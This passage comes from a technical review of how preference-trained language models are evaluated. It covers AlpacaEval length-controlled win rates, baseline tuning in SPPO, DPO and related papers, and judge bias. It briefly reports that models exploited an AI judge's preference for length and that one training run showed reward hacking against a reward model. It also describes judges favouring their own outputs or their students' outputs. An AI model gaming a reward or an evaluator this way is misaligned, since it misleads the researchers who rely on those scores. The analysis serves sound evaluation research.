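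These 38 models ranged widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Papers on DPO often compare models that are trained from the same starting point and whose scores differ by only two or three points. A correlation of 0.98 across the whole leaderboard does not show that the LC win rate can rank such similar models correctly.

### The March 2024 leaderboard

The change of metric reordered the leaderboard. These are some of the models near the top on 19 March 2024:

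| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |

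Later papers copied the Snorkel model's recipe as their iterative DPO baseline. The version compared here has 7 billion parameters and picks the best of 16 responses. Its raw win rate was almost six points higher than that of Claude 3 Opus, but its length-controlled win rate was more than ten points lower.

The models that fell furthest in rank were open models with preference training, while proprietary models, which often wrote shorter responses, generally rose. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. This may not have been deliberate, since preference training often lengthens responses. But the open model Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, which wrote fairly short responses, rose five places.

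### Reading the gap between the two rates

The LC win rate is usually above the raw win rate when a model's responses are shorter than the opponent's average of 2,049 characters, and below it when they are longer. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven preference methods for one pass each. Six of the resulting models averaged under 2,000 characters per response, and all six had LC win rates above their raw ones. The seventh averaged 2,155 characters, and its LC win rate was three points below its raw one.

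Some papers use this gap as evidence about a training method. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a modified DPO loss with ordinary DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The modified loss gave a larger LC-minus-raw gap in 14 of them, which the paper interprets as less exploitation of length. The gap is a reasonable rough sign of this, but its size in points also depends on how good the model is. A length term of 0.46 raises a win rate of 50% by 11 points, but a win rate of 5% by less than 3.

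Odds give a fairer comparison than percentage points of how much length control affects different models. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a raw win rate of 16.7% and an LC win rate of 4.8% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct before any further training. For Gemma-3-4B-IT, the figures are 55.0% and 39.0%. Gemma's win rate falls by more points, 16 compared with 12, but length control roughly halves its odds of winning and divides Qwen's by about four, so the correction is much stronger for Qwen.

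LC win rates also have smaller standard errors, about 0.8 points in Zhao and colleagues' main results, compared with 1.5 for raw win rates. This is probably because the LC win rate averages predictions from a smooth formula, which vary less between instructions than the judge's actual preferences do. A standard error based on the variation in these predictions leaves out uncertainty about the length coefficient and about whether the formula is right, so it can make an LC result look more certain than it is.

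### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their metric with two simpler corrections that users of AlpacaEval had proposed. The *length-balanced* win rate averages the tested model's win rate on instructions where its response is longer than the opponent's and its win rate on those where it is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer response to 700 of the 805 instructions and wins 40% of those, but only 20% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 37%, and its length-balanced win rate is 30%.

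The *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. The divisor is larger for models that write longer responses.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncating poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
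| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

A model can easily exploit the length-balanced win rate by truncating all but a few excellent responses. Those few may then be the only ones longer than the opponent's, in which case they determine half the score. The length-normalised win rate resists truncation better than the LC win rate does, but it no longer behaves like a win rate. Dubois and colleagues preferred the LC win rate for that reason and because it did slightly better on the other two tests.

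Other benchmarks have adopted the regression in simpler forms. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it to compare translation models and puts the minimum at about 400 items per comparison. It reports only raw win rates for smaller comparisons in each translation direction.

### Comparing responses of similar length

The regression can estimate the effect of length reliably only if the tested model sometimes writes responses about as long as the opponent's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If every response is three to five standard deviations longer than the opponent's, the tanh of the length difference is above 0.995 for all of them. The length term is then almost constant, and the regression can't separate it from the model term. Because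 the length coefficient is penalized, the regression tends to attribute the effect to the model instead, so a model that is always verbose may receive too little correction.

One alternative is to use only the pairs in which the two responses are similar in length. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does this to compare two methods of answering questions from retrieved documents. On computer-science questions, one method won 57.4% of all comparisons but only 50.0% of those in which the lengths differed by at most 200 characters. On materials-science questions, the same method's win rate fell only from 58.9% to 56.1%. Its apparent advantage in computer science may therefore have come from length. But discarding pairs leaves less data, and the 95% confidence interval around the 50.0% ran from 39.8% to 60.4%.

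Hu and colleagues avoid discarding pairs by giving the opponent several answers to each instruction. In their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo answers every instruction once in each of five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's response with the answer in the same band. They tested this on GPT-4 Turbo's own responses to three prompts, one of which (the "quality" prompt below) asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. They also asked people to judge the pairs.

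| Prompt | LC win rate | People's preference, original opponent | People's preference, matched lengths | Judge's preference, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that the LC win rate is badly misaligned with human preferences, by as much as 24 points. But people were judging responses of different lengths, and the LC win rate is meant to remove the effect of that difference. Human preferences at matched lengths are a better test, and the LC win rate differs from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

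These are still large errors for a metric that researchers use to separate methods a few points apart. By the LC win rate, the responses produced with the quality prompt were slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo's usual ones, but people preferred them at matched length. However, the two approaches don't measure quite the same thing, because AdapAlpaca changes the length of the opponent's answers, whereas the LC win rate estimates the effect of changing the length of the tested model's. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length may alter its quality.

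*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in the prompt, since many instructions don't make clear how long a good answer should be. Evaluators then don't have to guess what a model would have written at another length, but the evaluation also tests whether the model can follow a length limit.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. They compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after DPO, which had lengthened its responses by about 40%. Against answers of similar length, DPO's gain in raw win rate shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13-billion one and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70-billion one. Length therefore accounted for between a sixth and a third of the apparent improvement.

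## Comparing new methods with iterative DPO

Researchers usually test a new training loss by running the iterative loop twice, once with the new loss and once with DPO's. Both runs start from the same model, use the same prompts and labeller, and sample the same number of responses. If only the loss differs, any difference in the final scores should come from the loss.

In practice, the two runs differ in more than the loss. They train on responses from the same model only in the first round. After that, each run samples from its own model, so the training pairs differ. Researchers also have to tune each loss separately, because a learning rate or $\beta$ that suits one may not suit the other. The result therefore depends on how thoroughly they tune the baseline.

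SPPO is a good example of how much this matters, because Wu and colleagues trained their own iterative DPO baseline and also evaluated Snorkel's.

### The game behind SPPO

SPPO treats preference training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that the labeller prefers its response. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one policy can gain only at the other's expense. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

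$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

DNO also aims for this Nash equilibrium. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and the labeller always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits these preferences. A policy that always writes A loses every time to one that always writes C. The equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

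In theory, each round of SPPO makes the same update as DNO. Taking logarithms of that update gives a target for every response:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x)$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from the current policy, $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, and $Z_t(x)$ is the normaliser.

DPO removes the normaliser by subtracting the loser's equation from the winner's. Wu and colleagues instead replace $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$ and fit each response separately, with a squared loss:

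$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

A response should become more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half the time. The estimate $\hat P$ is the average of PairRM's probabilities over the five sampled responses.

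The constant $\eta/2$ is a rough approximation that assumes the labeller's verdicts are coin flips. For a labeller that ranks all responses in a strict order, the right constant would be $\log\big((e^\eta - 1)/\eta\big)$. The experiments use $\eta = 1000$, which makes this about 993 instead of 500. The paper argues that the constant acts like a baseline in reinforcement learning, which reduces variance and doesn't have to be exact.

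### Three losses on the same pair

The experiment also includes an iterative version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. (It is unrelated to the 2025 paper with the same initials on models that classify their own preferences.) Write $a$ for the winner's implicit reward and $b$ for the loser's, and suppose the labeller is certain which response is better. The three losses are then

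$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a-b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = (a-b-1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2$$

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winner up, loser down | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but much further | 2 | −2 | 0.02 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 0 | 4.5 |

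DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the winning and losing responses widens, while IPO's is lowest at a gap of 1. Both depend only on the gap, so neither penalises a drop in the winner's probability if the loser's drops further. SPPO's loss does penalise such a drop, which Wu and colleagues consider particularly important when each prompt has only one pair.

The protection is very weak at their own setting, though. With $\eta = 1000$, $\beta$ is 0.001, so an implicit reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 500, which training never comes close to. If the winner's log-ratio fell to −10, its implicit reward would be −0.01, and the loss would push it back up only 2% harder than at the first update.

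Early in training, SPPO should move the model in nearly the same direction as DPO, raising the probability of the winning response and lowering that of the losing one. But DPO's updates shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly, whereas SPPO's stay near full strength. SPPO also makes larger updates for responses with more decisive win rates. These differences probably explain more of SPPO's advantage in the experiments than its protection of the winner's probability does.

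### What the convergence theorem covers

SPPO provably approaches the equilibrium. The duality gap measures the remaining distance and equals twice the amount by which the strongest possible challenger's win rate exceeds 50%. A gap of 0.1 means that some policy can win 55% of the time. After $T$ rounds with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the network can represent the exact solution of every round, and that training finds it. It also uses true win rates, which the experiments only estimate from five samples. A bigger limitation is that the guarantee applies to the average policy,

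$$\bar\pi_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t$$

Using this policy would require keeping the model from every round and picking one at random for each response. In the experiments, as in ordinary use, all responses come from the latest model, which may never converge. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that mostly writes A moves towards C, then B, then back towards A, while the average over all rounds stays near one third for each.

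The bound is also far from informative for three rounds with $\eta = 1000$, so the case for SPPO rests on its benchmark results. With these values, the minimum win rate that the inequality in the proof guarantees the average policy is at most 0.05% against any challenger, and there is no guaranteed minimum against a challenger that differs much from the starting model.

### The AlpacaEval 2.0 results

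Wu and colleagues used the Snorkel recipe's sampling and pairing procedure for all three losses. They chose the settings for each loss by average win rate, as judged by PairRM, on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They don't report which values they tried for DPO or which $\beta$ they chose.

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
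| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 |

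DPO's second round raised its raw win rate by 4.0 points but its length-controlled (LC) win rate by only 0.4. IPO's raw win rate rose by 2.6 points in the second round while its LC win rate fell by 2.7, and its responses grew by almost 1,000 characters. A paper that reported only raw win rates would have shown progress for both methods.

SPPO improved on both measures in every round. Its LC lead over DPO was 1.0 point after the first round, the only one in which both methods trained on responses from the same model. The lead grew to 2.7 points after the second round and 6.2 after the third, partly because DPO's score fell in the third. SPPO's lead is 4.3 points if we compare each method's best round instead of its last.

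SPPO also gets more information from the labeller than DPO. PairRM compares the same five responses for both methods, but DPO uses only which response won, while SPPO uses the estimated win rates. To check how much the extra comparisons help, Wu and colleagues re-ran SPPO with win rates estimated from the winner and loser alone. The final LC win rate was 28.26%, almost the same as before, though the raw win rate dropped to 28.22%. Averaging over five responses therefore isn't the source of SPPO's advantage under length control. But this version still used PairRM's probabilities, so the test doesn't show how SPPO would do with plain winner-and-loser labels.

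PairRM ranked the final models differently, preferring IPO's third-round responses to SPPO's. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO had exploited a preference for length in PairRM, but another of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses reduced the average length from 1,676 to 1,529 characters for the starting model and from 2,736 to 2,616 for Snorkel's model. Whatever the cause, IPO's PairRM win rate was a poor guide to its LC win rate. PairRM win rate was also the criterion for tuning every baseline, so the chosen DPO settings may not have been the best as judged by GPT-4.

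### A stronger baseline from the same recipe

Snorkel trained its model with the same recipe and starting model as the DPO baseline, so it can be used to check that baseline. Wu and colleagues ran the benchmarks on the released model themselves.

| Measure | SPPO | Wu and colleagues' DPO, round 3 | Snorkel's DPO | SPPO's lead over their DPO | SPPO's lead over Snorkel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
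| LC win rate | 28.5% | 22.3% | 26.4% | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Raw win rate | 31.0% | 23.4% | 30.2% | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.59 | 7.09 | 7.58 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 66.4 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

On every measure, most of SPPO's lead disappears when it is compared with Snorkel's model. The two DPO runs differ by 4.1 points in LC win rate, about twice SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model. Since both runs use the same recipe, the difference must come from settings the recipe doesn't specify, such as $\beta$, the learning rate or the number of passes over the data.

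SPPO still had some advantages over Snorkel's model. Its responses were about 570 characters shorter, and it scored 23.3% on Arena-Hard to Snorkel's 20.7%. When PairRM was used to select the best of 16 responses from each model, SPPO had a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 32.1% to Snorkel's 30.0%, while their raw win rates were nearly equal. A reasonable estimate is that, on this base model, SPPO improved on a well-run DPO baseline by about two points in LC win rate, with less increase in response length.

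Three rounds of SPPO raised the LC win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%. The paper includes no DPO run on that model, so this much larger gain has no control.

### The same baseline two years later

Baselines can outlive the experiments that produced them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, start from the observation that PairRM often gives a confident verdict on two responses with nearly the same meaning. SPPO then trains the model to separate responses that barely differ. Their remedy is to shrink the labeller's verdict towards 50% as the responses become more alike:

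$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big)$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the two responses, measured by a small, separate text-embedding model, with 1 meaning identical and negative values set to 0. If PairRM gives the winner a 90% win rate, the training target becomes 52% when $S$ is 0.95 and 82% when $S$ is 0.2. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's own internal representations of the winner and the loser. Because $S$ doesn't depend on the order of the responses, the two players' adjusted win rates still add up to 1, so the game keeps the structure that SPPO's theorem requires.

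S-SPPO reached an LC win rate of 30.8% on Mistral and 41.0% on Llama after three rounds, compared with 28.5% and 38.8% for SPPO. The SPPO figures come from the original SPPO paper, but Chen and colleagues also generated new responses from the released SPPO models and scored them with a different version of the judge. In this more closely matched comparison, S-SPPO led by 1.2 points on Mistral and 2.7 on Llama. The new responses from the final Mistral SPPO model averaged 2,294 characters, compared with 2,163 in the original evaluation, so something in the generation procedure had changed.

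They then removed each component in turn on Llama. With this judge, SPPO scored 44.8% on its own, 46.2% with only the adjusted targets, 45.2% with only the representation term, and 47.5% with both. Part of the benefit could come from smaller targets. Multiplying every target by the same factor below 1 has the same effect as lowering $\eta$, and the paper doesn't compare S-SPPO with SPPO at a lower $\eta$.

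The DPO and IPO baselines are more of a problem because the text describes them as the authors' own implementations, but all their scores match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal, and all their mean lengths match to the character. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce those results so exactly. S-SPPO's apparent 8.5-point lead over iterative DPO on Mistral is therefore over the weaker DPO run of 2024, while its lead over Snorkel's model is 4.5 points. The table has no scores from the second judge for DPO, IPO or Snorkel's model.

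The paper's text also misstates the starting model's LC win rate. It reports that S-SPPO roughly doubled Mistral's LC win rate, from 14.72% to 30.84%, but 14.72% is the raw win rate. The table gives the LC win rate as 17.11%, so the increase was a factor of 1.8.

### Methods that aim to make the last model converge

SPPO's theorem covers the average policy, but people use a single model. Some other researchers have tried to close this gap by adding a KL penalty to the payoffs. The last policy then converges, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In the example with three responses, if the reference policy mostly writes A, that equilibrium also leans towards A. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) places Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, in this group of methods.

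Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) tries to reach the equilibrium of the original game. It uses two KL penalties:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[A_k(x,y,y')\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

The advantage $A_k$ measures how much better $y$ does against $y'$ than a baseline would. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference that stays fixed for many steps, which stops the policy from cycling. The last term keeps each step small. In theory, each step multiplies the distance to the penalised equilibrium by $1/(1+\eta\alpha)$. MPO then moves the reference to the policy it has reached and starts again, and the sequence of penalised equilibria approaches the original equilibrium.

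The theoretical version solves each penalised game exactly or almost exactly, while the practical version updates the reference after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the policy has converged. The practical version also trains with a policy-gradient method on fresh samples, so it differs from iterative DPO in much more than the loss.

Wang and colleagues compared MPO with PPO and two versions of iterative DPO, using a Llama-3-8B model after SFT. They tested on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions from existing benchmarks chosen to resemble real user queries. One version of iterative DPO paired the best and worst of four responses, and the other used eight. MPO beat all three baselines, and iterative DPO did better with eight responses than with four. They conclude that iterative DPO's performance depends heavily on how many responses it samples. Tsai and colleagues, however,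 found that varying this number had almost no effect, so the result may depend on the labeller or the benchmark.

MPO draws only about three responses per prompt (one from the current policy, one from the opponent and one to set the baseline), so sampling effort doesn't explain its win over iterative DPO. But iterative DPO wasn't tuned, and ran with its software's default settings apart from the maximum length. The two methods also used different labellers. MPO learned from a model that compares two responses, while DPO and PPO learned from a reward model that scores each one separately. This is a smaller concern than the lack of tuning, because both labellers were trained on the same preference data and did about equally well on RewardBench.

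Experiments within MPO better isolate the effects of its parts. In a safety test, a Gemma-2B model trained for three rounds against an opponent that was periodically updated to the latest policy. GPT-4o preferred this model's responses in 79.5% of cases and the SFT model's in 9.6%. With the same number of prompts but without updating the opponent, the figures were 30.1% and 15.7%. The remaining cases were ties.

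Wang and colleagues also tried a version of MPO that subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but their results differed. On a safety measure where lower is better, the main version reduced the starting model's score from 6.37 to −11.38, while the other reduced it only to −4.81. The second version used a smaller $\alpha$, which may account for some of the difference. Still, implementation can evidently matter as much as the choice between two methods, so a better result is not necessarily due to better theory.

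### Giving DPO the same search

*AdaDPO* tests its baseline more fairly. It trains both methods with every combination of four learning rates and four values of $\beta$, from 0.005 to 0.1, and scores all 32 models. The experiment uses ordinary DPO with a single pass over fixed pairs, but the same design would work equally well for the iterative loop.

DPO's gradient weighs the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses equally, but it is uneven with respect to the probabilities themselves. If the winner has a probability of 0.10 and the loser 0.02, the gradient with respect to the winner's probability is only a fifth as large as the gradient with respect to the loser's. AdaDPO changes this weighting by giving the winner its own coefficient, which grows as the model comes to favour the winner over the loser. In the version used for the experiments, the coefficient depends on averages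 over tokens and is at most twice the loser's.

| Measure | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best LC win rate | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| Best raw win rate | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Settings with the higher LC win rate | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Settings with the higher raw win rate | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 |

The best LC scores differ by 1.9 points, about one standard deviation as the paper reports it for each score. The full grid of 16 comparisons is more persuasive. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, one method or the other would win at least 13 by luck only about 2% of the time. The comparisons share training data and test prompts, so they aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that. Still, the gain doesn't depend on one lucky setting, and it doesn't extend to Arena-Hard.

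Even here the search wasn't quite equal, because AdaDPO has an extra setting, the limit on the winner's coefficient. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the better of two learning rates, the LC win rate was 44.2% with a limit of 2, 40.5% with 2.5 and 34.9% with 10. The paper calls performance robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the 3.7-point drop from 2 to 2.5 is nearly twice the headline gain. The paper also picks each method's best setting by its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 itself, which biases both methods' scores upward.

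Searching over settings for only the new method is a bigger problem. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a penalty to DPO that lowers the probability of the reference model's most likely response whenever the trained model still ranks a pair incorrectly. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new method had an LC win rate of 46.4%, compared with 41.8% for DPO. Sun searched over three types of penalty, four ways of weighting it and several strengths, and ranked the results by AlpacaEval's LC win rate. The five best combinations on Llama ranged from 43.5% to 46.4%. Sun reports no comparable search for DPO.

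A tuned DPO baseline might have erased the difference between Sun's new method and DPO. Three papers report an LC win rate for the same Llama model after one round of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts: 40.3% in the SimPO paper, 41.8% in Sun's and 46.4% in AdaDPO's. The AdaDPO figure is the best of 16 settings and equals the score of Sun's new method. The three papers may have used different training pairs, so tuning may not explain the whole six-point spread. But a reader who sees only "DPO" in a results table can't tell which of these baselines was used.

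### What a fair comparison has to match

A comparison should at least try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using prompts that aren't in the final benchmark. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, but their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best of the 16 will appear, on average, about 3.2 points better than it is. If the new method gets 16 tries and DPO gets one, that difference alone can produce a gain large enough to publish.

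Both methods should also use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Comparing one method's best round with another's last is unfair, especially when later rounds can make a model worse. The same rule should apply within a round. Wu and colleagues took the model after the first of 18 scheduled passes over each round's data. Chen and colleagues write that they trained for 18 passes and kept the checkpoint that PairRM rated highest, although their reported training time of 16 minutes per round suggests far fewer passes. If one method can choose from 18 checkpoints and the other has only one, the first has an advantage unrelated to its loss function.

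Papers should report how many samples and labeller calls each method uses. With 20 comparisons per prompt, PairRM makes about 400,000 comparisons in a round of 20,000 prompts. SPPO and its DPO baseline both need these comparisons. When a new method needs more samples or labeller calls, the baseline should get the same budget, as either more candidates or more prompts. Both methods should also use the same labeller; otherwise the experiment partly compares labellers.

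If a stronger model writes some of the responses for one method, it should also write them for the other. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for both when they compared DNO with SPIN.

Comparisons need to match both the number of prompts and the number of rounds, because three rounds of 20,000 prompts expose the model to three times as much data as one round. A useful control is a single round of DPO on all 60,000 prompts, with the same number of samples per prompt. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from repeating the loop and how much came from the extra data.

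The available figures suggest that a single round of DPO could be a demanding control. With the second judge in Chen and colleagues' paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from an LC win rate of 28.3% to 44.8% after three rounds of SPPO. In *AdaDPO*, the same model rose from 28.5% to 46.4% after one pass of well-tuned DPO over about 60,000 pairs. The comparison isn't fair, because the two experiments may have used different labellers and the DPO figure benefits from selection on the benchmark. Still, results for any three-round method should be reported alongside those for a single round of DPO.

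## What length control leaves uncorrected

Even if two training runs use the same prompts, labeller and tuning budget, their final win rates depend on the length of the responses, the models used as judge and opponent, and the prompts in the benchmark. Length control removes only part of the effect of length and doesn't correct for the choice of judge, opponent or benchmark prompts.

### Gaining points through length

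Changing only the length of a model's responses can move its length-controlled (LC) win rate from 23% to 29%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found this on AlpacaEval with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO to keep within a stated word limit. The paper first set the limit for each instruction to the length of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, then multiplied all the limits by a common factor and scored the same model again. The lowest score about matched that of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the highest about matched that of Mistral Medium.

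Those six points are as large as SPPO's lead over the DPO baseline that Wu and colleagues trained. A training method that happens to move a model towards the best-scoring length will gain LC points even if it improves nothing else.

One method can also have a higher raw win rate than another but a lower LC win rate. In the same experiments, ordinary DPO gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a raw win rate of 25.8%, compared with 22.7% for DPO with length limits. The LC win rates were 26.3% and 26.5%, respectively.

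Training can also make responses shorter, and the LC win rate may then rise much faster than the raw one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with GRPO and with their own algorithm, DPPO, in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO restricts updates according to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, whereas DPPO restricts them according to how much probability has moved. Both runs used the same external reward model.

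| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

GRPO raised the raw win rate by 2.8 points and the length-controlled win rate by 17.7. The length correction accounts for the entire difference of about 15 points. The benchmark's standard opponent averages 2,049 characters per response. The starting model's responses were much longer, and the correction lowered its win rate by 10 points. The GRPO model's responses were shorter, and the correction raised its win rate by 5 points.

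GRPO deserves some credit for the 17.7-point gain in length-controlled win rate, because the model kept its raw win rate with little more than half the text. But no judge compared the two models at equal length, and the gain depends on length coefficients fitted separately for each model. A reader who saw only the raw win rates would judge GRPO's effect very differently from one who saw only the length-controlled rates.

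Qi and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to help choose the checkpoint. DPPO's reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model exploits the reward model's errors, and report the results from step 150.

### When almost every response is longer

The regression behind the LC win rate can't separate length from quality when nearly all of a model's responses are far longer than the opponent's. Suppose that they are all at least three standard deviations longer, and that the model wins 18% of the time. Two very different explanations fit these results almost equally well:

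| Explanation | Model term | Length coefficient | Predicted raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length makes no difference | −1.5 | 0 | 18% | 18% |
| A weaker model gains from its length | −2.1 | 0.6 | 18% | 11% |

The penalty on large length coefficients favours attributing a verbose model's wins to the model itself rather than to length, so its score still includes whatever it gained from verbosity. This is an inference from the formula, as Dubois and colleagues did not test such a model.

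Very long responses could even raise the LC win rate. Suppose a model sometimes rambles until it reaches the token limit, and loses whenever it does. The regression would attribute those losses to length, fit a negative coefficient and predict a higher win rate at equal length. As when a developer truncates responses that are likely to lose, the model would get credit for responses it did not write.

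### The judge and the training data

Changing the judge can move an LC win rate by more than most training methods do. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same comparisons, always with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent:

| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate | GPT-4's (June 2023) | Mistral Large's | Claude 3 Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.7% | 20.5% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
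| Mistral Large | 28.9% | 34.3% | 45.5% | 47.5% |

Mistral Large scores 28.2% with Claude as the judge and 45.5% when it judges itself. This gap is weak evidence of self-preference, because Mistral Large gives every model in the table a higher score than the other judges do. Its odds of winning are 1.7 times as high under its own judging as under GPT-4 Turbo's, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's odds rise by the same factor. All three judges rank the four models in the same order, which is reassuring for models this far apart but is little evidence that the judges would agree on two versions of one model that differ by two points.

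A judge may also favour models that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of responses. The three large models then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

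The paper's leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. If a student wins 60% of the time according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% higher. The score averages this relative difference, not the difference in percentage points, over the two students.

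| How the judge relates to the source of the training data | Training | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | SFT | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | SFT | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO | 5.2% |

All four figures are for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences. A measure based on disagreement between two judges cannot detect a preference that both share.

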